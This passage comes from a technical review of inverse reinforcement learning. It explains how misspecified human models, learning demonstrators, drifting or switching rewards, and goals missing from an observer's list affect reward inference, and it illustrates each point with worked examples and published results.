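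Pooling both kinds of trial would not help either. Children never took the detour when they were helping, but took it more often than not when they were playing. Combining the two sticker groups gives 12 detours out of 38, so children would appear to mildly dislike walking around in circles.

### How much a wrong model of behaviour matters

Every model of behaviour is wrong to some extent, so the practical question is how large an error in the inferred reward this causes. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, set up the problem as follows. A person has a true reward function $R^*$, and some process $g$ turns it into behaviour. The observer assumes a different process, $f$, and looks for a reward function $R_h$ that would produce the same behaviour under its own assumption:

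$$f(R_h) = g(R^*)$$

If $f$ and $g$ differ, $R_h$ may differ from $R^*$ even with unlimited data.

Some mistakes are harmless. An observer with the wrong value of $\beta$ gets the scale of the reward wrong but still ranks all policies correctly. More generally, an observer using the Boltzmann model will identify the best policies as long as the person is most likely to take the best action in every state and has some chance of taking each of the others. By contrast, Skalse and Abate proved that the assumption of perfectly optimal behaviour is not robust to any misspecification.

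This helps explain why the abandoned blue draft leads to a worse error than the original tile example. In the original, red was more common overall, so the single fixed reward correctly ranked red above blue and got only the strength of the preference wrong. The abandoned draft makes blue more common in the record, so the observer gets the ranking wrong too.

Later results are more pessimistic. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measured the distance between reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that they rank every policy in the same order. They proved that for any model in which behaviour changes smoothly with the reward, including the Boltzmann model, an arbitrarily small difference between the assumed and actual behaviour can put the inferred reward at a distance arbitrarily close to 1 from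 the true one. A slight mistake about how quickly later rewards lose value, or about what each action leads to, can also produce a distance of at least 0.5, which they describe as very large.

In the tile example, someone with a $\theta$ of 0.02 picks red 50.5 percent of the time, and someone with −0.02 picks it 49.5 percent of the time. They behave almost identically but rank the colours in opposite orders. Exploratory work often falls in this range because people try several options about equally often. One extra blue tile in the first ten could make an observer conclude that the person prefers blue.

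Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, also found that a tiny error in the model can cause a huge error in the reward. But their proof relies on a person who behaves oddly at exactly the actions the observer happens to have recorded, which they consider unlikely in practice. Under further assumptions, they proved a more encouraging result:

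$$\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \tilde\theta - \theta^* \rVert^2\right] \le \frac{2}{c}\, D$$

The left side is the average squared difference between the reward parameters the observer infers, $\tilde\theta$, and the true ones, $\theta^*$. $D$ measures how far the person's actual choices differ from the observer's model, averaged over the situations the person gets into. The constant $c$ is larger when the choice probabilities respond more sharply to the reward. If the bound holds, a better model of the person lowers the maximum error.

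The main assumption is roughly that once an action becomes less attractive as a reward parameter rises, it does not become attractive again as the parameter rises further. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation problem where this fails. Skalse and Abate also object that two reward functions with similar parameters can rank policies very differently, and that Hong and colleagues assume only one reward function fits the data best.

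Hong and colleagues tested their prediction with simulated people, some still learning the task, and with recordings of ten real people playing a game in which they had to land a spacecraft on a pad. The observer had to infer where the pad was. Its estimate improved as the researchers made its model of the players closer to how the ten people flew, and there was no sign that a small error in the model led to a terrible estimate.

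This is encouraging for inferring rewards from people who are clumsy or mistaken, but the pad, and so the goal, stayed fixed throughout each flight. The theory has the same limitation, because it measures how far the inferred reward is from the true one, and someone whose goal has not yet formed has no true reward for that goal. In the tile example, the later taste for red could serve as the standard, but the first ten choices would then depart so far from the model that even the bound Hong and colleagues proved would permit a large error.

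### Where a fixed reward works well

Assuming a fixed reward is still reasonable for practised tasks with a set target. If someone is copying a tile pattern from a drawing, a tile of the wrong colour is a slip. The improvement in Google Maps routes shows that a fixed reward can be very useful for driving, even though no driver fits the model exactly.

A set target also makes the inference easier. Skalse and Abate (2022) note that some of the negative results may disappear if the observer can rule out most reward functions in advance. For instance, if the observer knows that the person is rewarded for just one step, such as arriving at a particular place, a mistake about how quickly later rewards lose value no longer affects which policies are best. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), they allow that it may be possible to eliminate ambiguity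 and errors in the model in very narrow domains, though not in general.

In the sticker experiment, an observer that assumed that the children who were helping wanted the stickers and preferred a short walk would have predicted all 19 of their routes.

The purpose of the inference also matters. Skalse and Abate distinguish between using inverse reinforcement learning to copy what someone does and using it to find out what they want. A robot that copies a skilled welder can do good work with a reward function the welder would not recognise, but an assistant helping someone finish a drawing needs one that reflects what that person wants.

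Both practice and a set target affect what a fixed-reward method can infer. The people landing the spacecraft had a set target but little practice. Because they misjudged gravity, they tended to crash before moving far enough sideways, and an observer that mistook them for experts could infer the wrong location for the landing pad. The nine designers of the litter bin had years of practice, but they kept reinterpreting the assignment as they worked. A fixed reward might describe how such a designer draws a clean line or checks a measurement, which they have done thousands of times, even while their idea of the bin's purpose is still changing.

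## Inference from a person still learning a fixed goal

An observer can still assume that the reward is fixed but drop the assumption that the demonstrator knows it. It then treats the demonstrator as learning about their own goal from experience, and tries to account for that learning.

### Seeing the choices but not the rewards

The simplest models of this kind build on the multi-armed bandit, a standard model of learning by trial and error named after slot machines. Each round, a player picks one of several options, or "arms". Each option gives a random reward drawn from its own fixed probability distribution. The player sees only the reward from the option they picked, so they must divide the rounds between trying options and using the one that seems best. Researchers measure performance by regret, the total reward the player loses by not picking the best option every time.

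Chan and colleagues define the inverse bandit as a problem in which an observer sees a person's choices but not the rewards the person sees. Suppose someone picks one of several desk layouts each morning and finds out how well it suits them that day. The observer sees which layout they pick and has to work out how much they value each one. Every choice depends on how earlier mornings went, so the observer can't treat five mornings with the desk by the window as five independent pieces of evidence that the person likes it there.

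Watching someone learn can also be an advantage. In 1998 Stuart Russell, who introduced inverse reinforcement learning to AI researchers, asked whether an observer could infer the reward during learning rather than afterwards. Guo, Agrawal and colleagues showed in *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator* (2021) that this is possible for some kinds of learner. Someone who already knows the best layout will use it every morning, so an observer can't tell how much worse the others are. A learner will usually drop a terrible layout after a few tries but take longer to reject one that is nearly as good as the best. With standard learning methods, the number of tries a worse layout gets is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the difference in value between it and the best, so a layout half as far behind gets about four times as many tries.

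Guo and colleagues also proved a limit on how accurate the observer can be. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, then in the worst case

$$\mathbb{E}\left[|\hat\mu_i - \mu_i|\right] \ge \frac{1}{16}\min\left\{\frac{1}{\sqrt{n_i}},\,1\right\}$$

Here $\mu_i$ is the average reward of an inferior option, $\hat\mu_i$ is the observer's estimate of it, and $n_i$ is the expected number of times the person picks that option. With 4 picks the limit is about 0.03, and with 100 picks it is about 0.006. Someone who learns quickly picks inferior options only a few times, so the observer gets little evidence about them.

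Some learners reveal even less. Suppose a person tries layouts at random for a set number of mornings, then sticks with whichever did best. The observer learns which layout did best but not by how much, because the person would have tried them all equally often whatever the rewards. The methods of Guo and colleagues exploit the details of a particular learning rule, which the observer has to know. Expecting the observer to know the rule is reasonable when the demonstrator is software running a well-known algorithm, but less so when it is a person.

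### An assistant that cannot see the rewards

Chan and colleagues wanted to help the learner as well as understand them. In their assistive bandit, each round has three steps:

1. The person asks for an option, based on the options tried so far and the rewards that followed.
2. The assistant carries out that option or a different one. It knows every earlier request and every option it has carried out, but it has never seen a reward.
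3. The person sees which option the assistant carried out and receives the reward.

The assistant's job is to keep regret low. This is easy if the person already knows what they want and asks for the best option more often than any other. The assistant can carry out whichever option the person has requested most, and the total expected regret stays finite however long they continue. For example, if two layouts differ in value by 1 and the person asks for the better one 73 percent of the time, the total expected regret is at most about 9, according to the formula Chan and colleagues derived.

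A person who is still learning is harder to help, because their favourite may be only the best of the options they have tried properly. Chan and colleagues proved that an assistant can still achieve consistency, meaning that the average regret per round falls towards zero, provided that the person asks most often for the option with the best average reward so far. The assistant carries out the person's most frequent request in most rounds, but it also keeps trying every option at longer and longer intervals. The person's averages then approach the true values, the person comes to request the best option most often, and the extra trials add a negligible amount to the average regret.

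### How copying can lock in a mistake

Without those extra trials, an assistant that copies the most frequent request can leave the person with a poor option permanently. Suppose someone knows that the old layout of their desk is always worth 5 to them. A new layout is worth 10 on 70 percent of mornings and 0 on the rest, when the sun is in their eyes, so it is worth 7 on average. The person is a greedy learner, meaning that after trying the new layout once, they always ask for the layout with the higher average so far.

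On the first morning the person asks for the new layout, the assistant sets it up, and the sun is in their eyes. Their average for the new layout is now 0, so on the second morning they ask for the old one. Each layout has one request, and the assistant goes with the latest. On the third morning the person asks for the old layout again, which gives it a majority of the requests. They will never see the new layout again, so their average for it will stay at 0, and they will lose 2 a day on average. This happens to 30 percent of such people, because one bad first morning is enough to cause it.

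This person would have made the same mistake alone. The assistant fails them by treating repeated requests as evidence that they know what they like. It could have helped by setting up the new layout anyway on mornings 10, 20, 40, 80 and so on. If the new layout was worth 10 the first two times, its average would rise to 5 and then to 6.7. The person would ask for it from morning 21, and by morning 39 most of their requests would have been for it.

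Chan and colleagues proved the general result for a greedy learner choosing between one option of known value and one of unknown value. They also found a similar pattern when they trained an assistant to choose each round whether to act or let the person act. An assistant trained to help a learner first tried options on the person's behalf, then watched what the person chose, and finally used what it had learned. An assistant trained to help someone who already knew the values skipped the first stage.

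### Weak learners who are easy to help

Someone who learns well alone isn't always the easiest person to help. Suppose each reward is either 1 or 0, and a person asks for the same option again after a 1 but switches to another at random after a 0. This strategy, called win-stay-lose-shift, is poor because the person abandons even an excellent option after one bad result and keeps returning to inferior ones for as long as they play.

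With an assistant, however, win-stay-lose-shift has the advantage of revealing every reward. After the assistant carries out an option, the person asks for it again if the reward was 1 and for something else if it was 0. The assistant can therefore do as well as the best possible player who sees the rewards directly. In simulations with four options and 50 rounds, the strategy had an average regret of 3.5 with assistance, compared with 3.2 for the best unassisted strategy.

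The assistant can do well only if the person's requests carry enough information about which option is best. To choose the best of four options with at most a 10 percent chance of error, it needs at least 0.8 bits of information. One bit is the information gained from the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Across 12 simulated strategies, the more a strategy's first five requests revealed about the best option, the lower its regret with assistance tended to be (correlation −0.82).

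The assistant also needs a reasonable model of how the person learns. The table shows how assistance changed the total reward over 50 rounds in the simulations by Chan and colleagues.

| How the simulated person chooses | Assistant models this correctly | Assistant assumes the person knows the values |
|---|---|---|
| Usually picks the option with the best average so far | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Stays after a 1 and switches after a 0 | +3.75 | −1.97 |
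| Picks each option as often as it seems likely to be the best | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Gives extra credit to options it is unsure about | +2.43 | +1.28 |
| Follows a nearly optimal strategy | −0.71 | −1.50 |

Ignoring learning did harm in four of the five cases. A wrong model of learning could do harm too. The person who usually picked the option with the best average benefited only from an assistant trained for exactly that strategy. Yet that same assistant also helped the next three kinds of learner in the table, so an assistant may not always need to know precisely how someone learns. (The nearly optimal player lost out even with the correct model, because the researchers trained the assistants by an approximate method and there was little left to improve.)

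### When a change of behaviour reveals more than steady behaviour

In a bandit, the person learns only how much they like each option. Giles and Chan extended the idea to longer tasks, in which the person may also have to learn what their actions do. Their observer models a separate learner for each candidate reward function and compares each with the real person.

1. The observer gives each candidate a prior probability, and gives each imagined learner the same starting estimates of how good every action is.
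2. It works out how likely each imagined learner would be to take the actions in the person's first demonstration, using the Boltzmann model, and updates the probability of each candidate accordingly.
3. It fills in the rewards that the person would have received during that demonstration if the candidate were correct.
4. It lets each imagined learner update its estimates from those rewards, then repeats the process with the next demonstration.

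Bayes' theorem works as before, but the choice probabilities now change as the learner gains experience:

$$P(R \mid D) \propto P(R)\prod_{i=1}^{n} P(a_i \mid s_i, \hat{Q}_{R,i})$$

In the standard formula, the person chooses by the true value of each action, $Q_R$. Here, $\hat{Q}_{R,i}$ is what someone with reward function $R$ would believe those values to be by step $i$, given their experience so far. The reward function stays the same throughout.

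Giles and Chan illustrate the difference with a choice between two actions, which can be pictured as pressing one of two buttons. One button usually produces an apple and the other a banana, but each sometimes produces the other fruit. The observer wants to know which fruit the person prefers. If the buttons are reliable, someone who understands them will show their preference by which one they press. But if each button produces either fruit half the time, that person has no reason to favour either button, and the observer will learn nothing however long they watch.

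A person's choices can reveal their taste even before they understand the buttons. Suppose they press the left button and get an apple. They will be more likely to press it again if they like apples, and more likely to try the right button if they prefer bananas. Say the fruit they like is worth 1 to them, the other is worth −1, $\beta$ is 1, and they treat the first result as typical of the left button. An apple lover will then press left again 73 percent of the time, and a banana lover 27 percent of the time. An observer who started with even odds and saw the person press left again would be 73 percent sure that the person liked apples.

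The observer learns nothing from the first press alone. The evidence comes from how the person responds to the apple, so the observer has to see which fruit came out as well as which button the person pressed. The inference also depends on the person mistakenly believing that the buttons do different things. With enough practice they would realise that both buttons do the same thing, and the observer could no longer tell from their choices which fruit they prefer.

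Giles and Chan confirmed this in a larger example with four candidate reward functions. They designed the functions so that someone who understood the task would behave identically under all four, which meant that watching such a person never helped the observer tell them apart. The observer's confidence in the true reward function approached 100 percent over 500 demonstrations when it watched a fairly reliable learner instead.

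### The cost of ignoring learning

Giles and Chan also tested what happens when the observer is wrong about how the demonstrator behaves. They used a simulated grid of 25 squares with one hole and two squares that gave rewards. Each reward could be any whole number from 0 to 4, so there were 25 candidate reward functions, each with a prior probability of 4 percent. The demonstrator sometimes slipped sideways instead of moving as intended.

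When the demonstrator was learning but the observer assumed they already knew the task, the posterior probability of the true reward function was barely above 4 percent after 181 demonstrations. It also ended up barely above 4 percent when the observer mistook an experienced demonstrator for a learner. An observer therefore can't safely assume that every demonstrator is learning.

Mistakes about the details of learning mattered less. The researchers varied a setting, from 0 to 1, that controls how much a learner judges a move by the rewards that followed it rather than by its own estimate of how good the next square is. When the demonstrator's true setting was 0.5, an observer who assumed any value from 0 to 0.8 gave the true reward function a probability of at least 20 percent. That is five times the prior, but it can still leave up to 80 percent on wrong reward functions. At the extremes,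 assuming the wrong setting was about as harmful as ignoring learning altogether.

An observer who ignored the person's learning did worst on the earliest demonstrations, which supports the common practice of letting people get used to a task before recording them. But leaving out those early attempts can also lose useful evidence. In randomly generated environments, each demonstration by a learner revealed less about the goal than one by an experienced person, but a series of them revealed more in total, because the learner also reacts to bad routes while the experienced person keeps repeating roughly the same good one.

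### What later methods recover

The early models left open how much an observer can learn from someone whose learning method it does not know exactly. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that this depends on what the observer can assume. An observer that knows only that the person's average regret per round eventually approaches zero can identify the best option but not how good the others are. For example, someone who picks thrillers every evening from the start might like all films equally or like only thrillers, and the observer can't tell which because the person has zero regret in both cases.

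The observer can recover more from a person who keeps making the mistakes the Boltzmann model predicts. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that this person's estimates gradually approach the true rewards, so over a long record the share of choices that goes to each option reveals the differences in reward. If someone ends up choosing thrillers 60 percent of the time, comedies 30 percent and westerns 10 percent, and $\beta$ is 1, thrillers are worth $\ln 2 = 0.69$ more than comedies, and comedies $\ln 3 = 1.10$ more than westerns. This works only if the person still chooses westerns now and then, so an observer may learn less about the tastes of someone who makes no mistakes.

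Another approach infers the reward from how much the person's behaviour changes. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents* (Sivakumar, Shen and colleagues, 2024) assumes that the learner adjusts its policy after each action, by an amount that depends on the reward. An observer who knows the learning rate can then infer the reward from the size of the adjustment. The observer cannot see the policy directly, so it groups successive attempts into bundles and estimates one policy for each. A larger bundle contains more evidence but also mixes behaviour from different stages of learning. The method recovered rewards in simple simulated navigation tasks, where the learner was a program that followed the assumed rule. An observer cannot look up a person's learning rate as it could a program's.

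An observer might also want to know what the person believes now, even if those beliefs are wrong. In *Learning from a Bandit Learner*, Petriconi, Menet and Vernade (2026) infer how much better a learner currently thinks one option is than another. Suppose a person chooses the window layout 70 percent of the time and the wall layout 30 percent, and is equally unsure about both. In one version of the method, if the standard deviation of their beliefs about each layout is 0.5, their choices imply that they think the window layout is better by about 0.52. If the standard deviation is 0.1, the same choices imply a difference of about 0.10, because a more certain person needs a smaller difference to favour one option.

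This method only works while the person is still exploring. With the larger standard deviation, someone who chooses the window 99.9 percent of the time thinks it is better by 3.1, and someone who chooses it 99.99 percent of the time thinks it is better by 3.7. An observer would need thousands of choices to tell these two people apart. Even during exploration, the method requires good estimates of the choice probabilities. In one of the simulations, the learner made at least 500 choices before each update of its beliefs, which is more than an observer could reasonably expect from someone arranging a desk.

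*Inverse Contextual Bandits* (Hüyük, Jarrett and van der Schaar, 2021) had already used the distinction between true and believed rewards to study professional decisions about US liver transplants. It drew on records of patients who joined the waiting list between 1995 and 2020. Its model treated the allocation of each available liver as a choice between the waiting patients, who differed in features such as age and whether they were on life support. The paper estimated how much weight the decision-makers gave to eight such features and how those weights changed over time. One version of the method assumes only that the weights tend to change gradually.

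Hüyük and colleagues interpret a change in these weights as a change in knowledge. This is plausible in medicine, where doctors learn which patients do well after a transplant. But doctors could also give more weight to age because they had come to care more about extending young patients' lives. The record of who received each liver could be the same in either case, and both changes would count as learning under the model.

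### From simulated learners to real people

Chan and colleagues acknowledged that their simulated strategies were a poor substitute for people and that their setting was unrealistically simple, since the situation was the same in every round. Lawrence Chan, the paper's first author, still thinks that people often discover their preferences through experience, but now worries that the setting was too simple to be interesting and thinks that even a small application to real human data would have made the paper much stronger. Chan also points out that the researchers trained their assistants by trial and error in simulation, which avoided the question of how to build a model of human learning into a practical system.

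In *Human-AI Learning Performance in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2018), Pandya, Huang and colleagues asked 52 people to play a game with six slot machines, in which an algorithm suggested a machine each round. Unlike in the assistive bandit, the person made the final choice. People playing alone had an average regret of 23 over 30 rounds. When run without a person, one algorithm had a regret of 23 and another had 36, but people did about equally well with either.

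People immediately switched to the suggested machine only about 4 percent of the time, or roughly once per game, but the suggestions affected what they chose later. Some people tried many machines early on and then settled, while others explored at the same rate throughout, so an assistant that assumed everyone learned in the same way would be wrong about many of them. The game set the payoffs, though, so the players were learning about the machines and not about their own tastes.

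*The MovieLens Beliefs Dataset* (2024) concerns what users of a film recommendation service believe about films before choosing them. In its model, two people who would enjoy a film equally may differ in how much they expect to enjoy it, and a recommendation helps only if it changes someone's expectations enough to change what they choose. Choices alone do not reveal how people learn what they like, so data on beliefs could help researchers check their assumptions about this learning.

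### A value waiting to be found

In all these models, experience gives the learner information about a reward that already exists. In the assistive bandit, each option's reward distribution is set before the first round, and trying the option reveals a little about it without changing it. Giles and Chan's imagined learners change their estimates after each demonstration, but the reward function that produces their rewards stays the same. Even Hüyük and colleagues, who follow beliefs that change over many years, assume that those beliefs are about a true reward.

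*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) allows a person's preference to change from round to round, but the whole sequence is fixed before the first round, so nothing the person does can affect it. The person always knows their current preference.

A fixed value is a reasonable assumption for someone finding out whether they like thrillers. It is harder to apply to the person who came to want a desk for drawing only after taking down a shelf. A bandit model would need to include "a desk for drawing" among its options from the start, with a value the person had not yet sampled. If the wish did not exist until the shelf came down, even a better model of learning could not infer it from the person's earlier choices.

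The assumption also matters when an assistant chooses which layouts to set up. If every layout has a fixed value, occasionally setting up a neglected one gives the person a few worse mornings at most, and may correct a mistake. But if using a layout can give someone a new goal, the assistant's choice of which layouts to try, and when, can influence what that person ends up wanting.

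## Inference when goals change or were never on the list

An observer can also stop assuming that the reward stays the same, or that the right goal is among its candidates. Researchers have mostly studied these two problems separately. Much of the work on changing rewards comes from neuroscientists who study the behaviour of mice. The work on missing goals comes from psychologists who study how people guess what others are doing, and from computer scientists who want to build better assistants.

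### Telling a change of goal from a slip

Two preferences explained the 20 tiles better than one, but most of the advantage disappeared if the observer had to work out where to split the tiles. A method for inferring changing rewards always has to find the splits itself, and it should not treat every odd action as a change of mind.

Suppose an observer again considers only two goals, a table with 90 percent red tiles and one with 90 percent blue, but now assumes a 5 percent chance that the person changes goals before each tile. The person lays a run of red tiles, then one blue tile, then more red. Either the blue tile was a slip while the person was still aiming for red, or the person switched to the blue goal and back. A blue tile is nine times less likely under the red goal than under the blue one. But switching and returning takes two changes, each 19 times less likely than keeping the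 same goal, so together they are 361 times less likely than no change. A slip is therefore about 40 times as probable as a double change.

After two blue tiles in a row, slips would still be the more probable explanation, by about 4.5 to 1. After three, two changes of aim become about twice as probable as three slips. The answer depends on how often the observer expects people to change their aim. If the observer had put the chance at 20 percent per tile, two blue tiles would have been enough to make two changes of aim the more probable explanation.

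Šošić and colleagues built this kind of persistence into their method for splitting a recording into sub-goals. The observer starts with a list of states and actions, the time of each action, and a model of what each action leads to. It then estimates a set of sub-goals, each a single state the person is heading for, and which sub-goal each action served. The method links each action to itself or to another action, and links are more likely between actions close together in time. Actions joined by links share a sub-goal. The observer doesn't have to fix the number of sub-goals in advance.

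Michini and How's earlier method ignored the order of actions, which made it hard to tell a noisy action from a real change of intention. Šošić and colleagues report that their method predicted behaviour better than the earlier one on simulated tasks and real-world data. Their method can also place a sub-goal at a state the person never reached. This is useful for abandoned work, since someone who clears away a half-finished blue design was working towards something that isn't on the table at the end.

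A split in the recording does not prove that the person's goal changed. As Šošić and colleagues point out, someone who knows their surroundings and acts rationally can seem to change policy either because their reward has changed or because their decisions depend on something the observer's description leaves out. Someone might move a monitor away from the window at ten and back at eleven because the sun has gone in. An observer that records the position of every object but not the light would infer a new goal.

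### Rewards that drift

A person's or an animal's wants may also change gradually. Ashwood, Jha and Pillow (2022), in *Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior*, modelled the reward as a mixture of a few fixed "goal maps" whose weights drift over time:

$$r_t(s) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \alpha_{k,t}\, u_k(s), \qquad \alpha_{k,t} = \alpha_{k,t-1} + \epsilon_k$$

Here $r_t(s)$ is the reward for being in state $s$ at time $t$. Each of the $K$ maps, $u_k$, assigns a reward to every state, and $\alpha_{k,t}$ is the weight on that map at time $t$. The weight changes at each step by a random amount, $\epsilon_k$, which is usually small.

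They applied this to recordings of mice in a dark maze with 127 junctions and end points. Ten thirsty mice could drink at a water port in one corner, and ten others had free access to water beforehand and no port in the maze. Each group had access to the maze for seven hours. The observer estimated both the maps and the weights from the mice's paths and the layout of the maze.

For the thirsty mice, the method found one map that rewarded the water port and another that rewarded the entrance, which led home. The water port was the most rewarding place at the start of a run, but the entrance became more rewarding after about six seconds. For the other mice, the method found a home map and a map the researchers called "explore", which rewarded many places around the maze but not the entrance.

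The model avoids fitting noise partly because it has few numbers to adjust. For a run of 20 seconds, a separate reward for every place at every second would take 2,540 numbers, while two maps and their weights take 294. The model also assumes that the weights drift gradually, which restricts them further. Ashwood and colleagues set aside a fifth of the runs and used them to choose the number of maps and the amount of drift. On those runs, the method predicted the mice's moves far better than methods with a fixed reward.

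It needs more than a hundred runs to do this, and they must all follow a similar course because they share one set of weights. The researchers therefore grouped the runs by similarity and analysed about 200 from each set of mice. This excluded roughly the first 25 runs by each mouse, when the animals were still learning the maze. Someone watching a person draw a chair has only one run to observe, and the early part often matters most.

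### Rewards that switch

Gradual drift describes thirst and tiredness better than it describes a sudden idea. *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (2023) instead models an animal as switching between separate intentions, each with its own reward function. The chance of switching depends only on the current intention. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency* (Ke, Wu and colleagues, 2025) presents a method called SWIRL, in which the chance of switching can also depend on where the animal is. The reward for a place can also depend on where the animal was a moment earlier.

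SWIRL repeats two steps until its estimates settle. It first estimates how likely the animal was to be in each mode at each moment, given the current reward functions. It then adjusts the reward functions and the switching probabilities to fit those estimates.

Ke and colleagues cut the recordings of the thirsty mice into 238 stretches of 500 steps, without first grouping similar runs. They fitted the model to 80 percent of the stretches and tested it on the rest. After comparing two to five modes, they chose three, which they named water, home and explore. They did not tell the model where the water or the entrance was, yet visits to the water port consistently came near the end of a period in water mode. In explore mode, a mouse already at the port gained more from leaving (1.0) than from staying (0.4), which makes sense because the port gave water at most once every 90 seconds.

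In a second experiment, mice wandered around an empty arena with no reward to find. The data were 159 sequences of 300 behaviours, such as sniffing, grooming and pausing. Letting the reward depend on the previous behaviour made the predictions worse here, which shows that a more complicated model can score worse when tested on unused data. Ke and colleagues suspect the cause was their data preparation, which merged repeated behaviours and so blurred the timing. The researchers had also measured dopamine, a brain chemical involved in reward, which provided a check on the inferred rewards that didn't rely on behaviour. In two of the five modes, the inferred rewards had correlations of 0.40 and 0.48 with changes in dopamine.

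These are good reasons to think that the mice's motives changed. But the mice kept returning to the same few motives, which gave the model many examples of each. A motive that appeared once, in the last ten minutes of one recording, would give the model much less data to fit. Ke and colleagues also assumed that the mice already knew the maze, so the model could represent any change in behaviour caused by learning only as a change of motive.

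### How many goals to allow

A person may give up on a goal because frustrations have built up. Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker (2026), in *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model*, simulated this with an agent that counts how often it hits a barrier. Each hit adds 15 percentage points to its chance of giving up, up to 90 percent. A model that looks only at the latest step or two cannot keep this count. Their method, PRISM, estimates how likely each goal is at each step using a small recurrent neural network, which carries a running summary of everything so far.

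PRISM then combines that estimate with the action. Suppose the network estimates a 70 percent chance that a mouse is heading for water and a 30 percent chance that it is heading home. The mouse turns left, which has a probability of 0.2 if it wants water and 0.8 if it wants to go home. Multiplying gives 0.14 for water and 0.24 for home, so the chance that it is heading home rises to 63 percent. The method repeatedly updates the network and the reward function for each goal until they fit the recordings. For the maze data, it also penalises rapid switching between goals.

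With three goals, PRISM had an average log-likelihood of −0.65 on unused recordings from the mouse maze, compared with −0.73 for SWIRL. Sheng and colleagues also applied PRISM to recordings of people operating a robot arm by remote control. The table shows how the fit to unused recordings changed with the number of goals.

| Number of goals | Mouse maze | Robot arm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.87 | −2.52 |
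| 2 | −0.76 | −1.81 |
| 3 | −0.65 | −1.43 |
| 4 | −0.59 | −1.17 |
| 5 | −0.55 | −0.97 |
| 6 | −0.52 | −0.82 |

The fit keeps improving as goals are added, so researchers cannot use it to determine how many goals there were. With four goals, the robot recordings split into approaching or leaving an object, grasping it, carrying it, and making small adjustments. With five or more, the segments became very short and captured brief gripper movements. Sheng and colleagues chose four because they could still interpret the segments.

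The scores may also overstate the model's fit. In the maze, the network's input at each step includes the mouse's move at that step. If the score uses the network's output from the same step, the model already has information about the move it is supposed to predict. This would improve its score and could help explain why extra goals never make the fit worse.

The robot recordings are the closest of these examples to human work, but the segments probably do not show people changing their minds. Someone who wants to put a pot on the stove has to approach the pot, grasp it and carry it there. Each stage can have its own reward function even though the person's goal never changes.

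### Why a goal with no prior probability stays at zero

All these methods still choose from a set of rewards that the observer is willing to consider. Bayes' theorem, written out in full for a goal $g$, shows why the observer can never infer a goal outside that set:

$$P(g \mid D) = \frac{P(D \mid g)\,P(g)}{\sum_{g'} P(D \mid g')\,P(g')}$$

The sum runs over every goal $g'$ on the observer's list. If the prior $P(g)$ is zero, the numerator is zero however well $g$ explains the behaviour. The posterior is then also zero, as long as some goal on the list could have produced that behaviour.

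Evidence can make a goal with a tiny prior likely, but no amount of evidence can raise a prior of zero. Suppose the observer gives a mostly red table a prior of one in a million and a mostly blue table the rest. Each red tile multiplies the odds in favour of red by 9, so after seven red tiles in a row, red is the more likely goal.

When a person's goal isn't on the observer's list, the observer will usually become confident in one that is. For example, someone might be using red tiles to spell a word on a blue background. An observer that considers only two possible goals, a mostly red table and a mostly blue one, will soon be nearly certain that the person wants the red one. It will keep handing over red tiles even when the person needs blue ones.

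One partial remedy is to add "something else" to the list. The observer might give this a prior of 1 percent and assume that someone with an unlisted goal picks each colour equally often. If five of the first ten tiles are red, the probability of "something else" rises to about 63 percent. The observer now has a good reason to ask the person a question, because it knows its list is probably inadequate but doesn't know which goal to add.

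### Proposing goals from partial results

People often guess goals that they were not considering a moment earlier. Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples*, modelled this with a game called Block Words, in which an observer watches someone stack lettered blocks and tries to guess the word. The model works as follows:

1. It looks at the letters stacked so far and proposes words that would complete them, using common letter sequences in English.
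2. It simulates how someone would go about building each proposed word, and gives more weight to words that make the observed moves sensible. It also corrects for how easily each word came up, so a word gains no advantage from being easy to think of.
3. It updates the weights of its earlier guesses in light of the latest move.
4. It randomly selects a small number of guesses to keep, favouring those with more weight, and repeats the process after the next move.

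Suppose someone has stacked "i" on top of "nk", and "pink" is now one of the model's candidate goals. The person then puts a "t" on top of the "p" block. "Pink" would still complete the letters in the tower, but someone who wanted to spell it would not have covered the "p", so the model gives "pink" much less weight and will probably drop it.

In the experiment, 100 people each watched 8 of 16 scenarios, typed their guesses at several points and removed those they no longer believed. The researchers measured how much each model's guesses overlapped with people's, on a scale from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical).

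| How the guesses arise | Overlap with people's guesses |
|---|---|
| Propose words and weigh them against the moves | 0.33–0.36 |
| Consider every possible word from the start | 0.31 |
| Complete the letters without considering the moves | 0.30–0.32 |
| Compare one half of the people with the other half | 0.44 |

The combined model matched people best when it kept only two guesses at a time. Like people, it could get stuck for a while on a misleading word. The advantage over considering every word is small, though, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues had adjusted the model to resemble the participants. They also tried several ways of proposing words. In one, the model started from a random tower, favouring towers that looked most like words. With two guesses, the overlap then fell to 0.29, lower than when considering every word. The result therefore depends on having a good source of proposals.

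The person stacking the blocks was spelling one fixed word throughout each scenario, while the observer's set of guesses grew and shrank. The model took its prior from an English word list, which allowed between 145 and 807 words in each scenario. The model saves computation by not considering the whole list at once, but it can only infer words on that list, so an invented name would have a prior of zero.

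### Goals as small programs

An observer can cover far more goals if it builds them from parts. In *Goals as Reward-Producing Programs*, Davidson, Todd and colleagues (2025) collected 98 single-player games that people had invented for a virtual room full of objects such as balls and blocks. They translated each game into a small computer program that scores a record of play. For example, a program could give one point each time a ball thrown from beside the desk lands in the bin.

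Programs can express conditions and the order of events, and a few parts can combine into infinitely many programs. An observer can still give every finite program a positive prior probability, as long as longer programs get less and the total is one. A game nobody has played then starts with a small probability instead of zero. Davidson and colleagues learned from the 98 examples which programs resemble human games and used what they learned to generate new ones. Raters could not reliably tell the new games from human ones when both came from similar parts of the program space.

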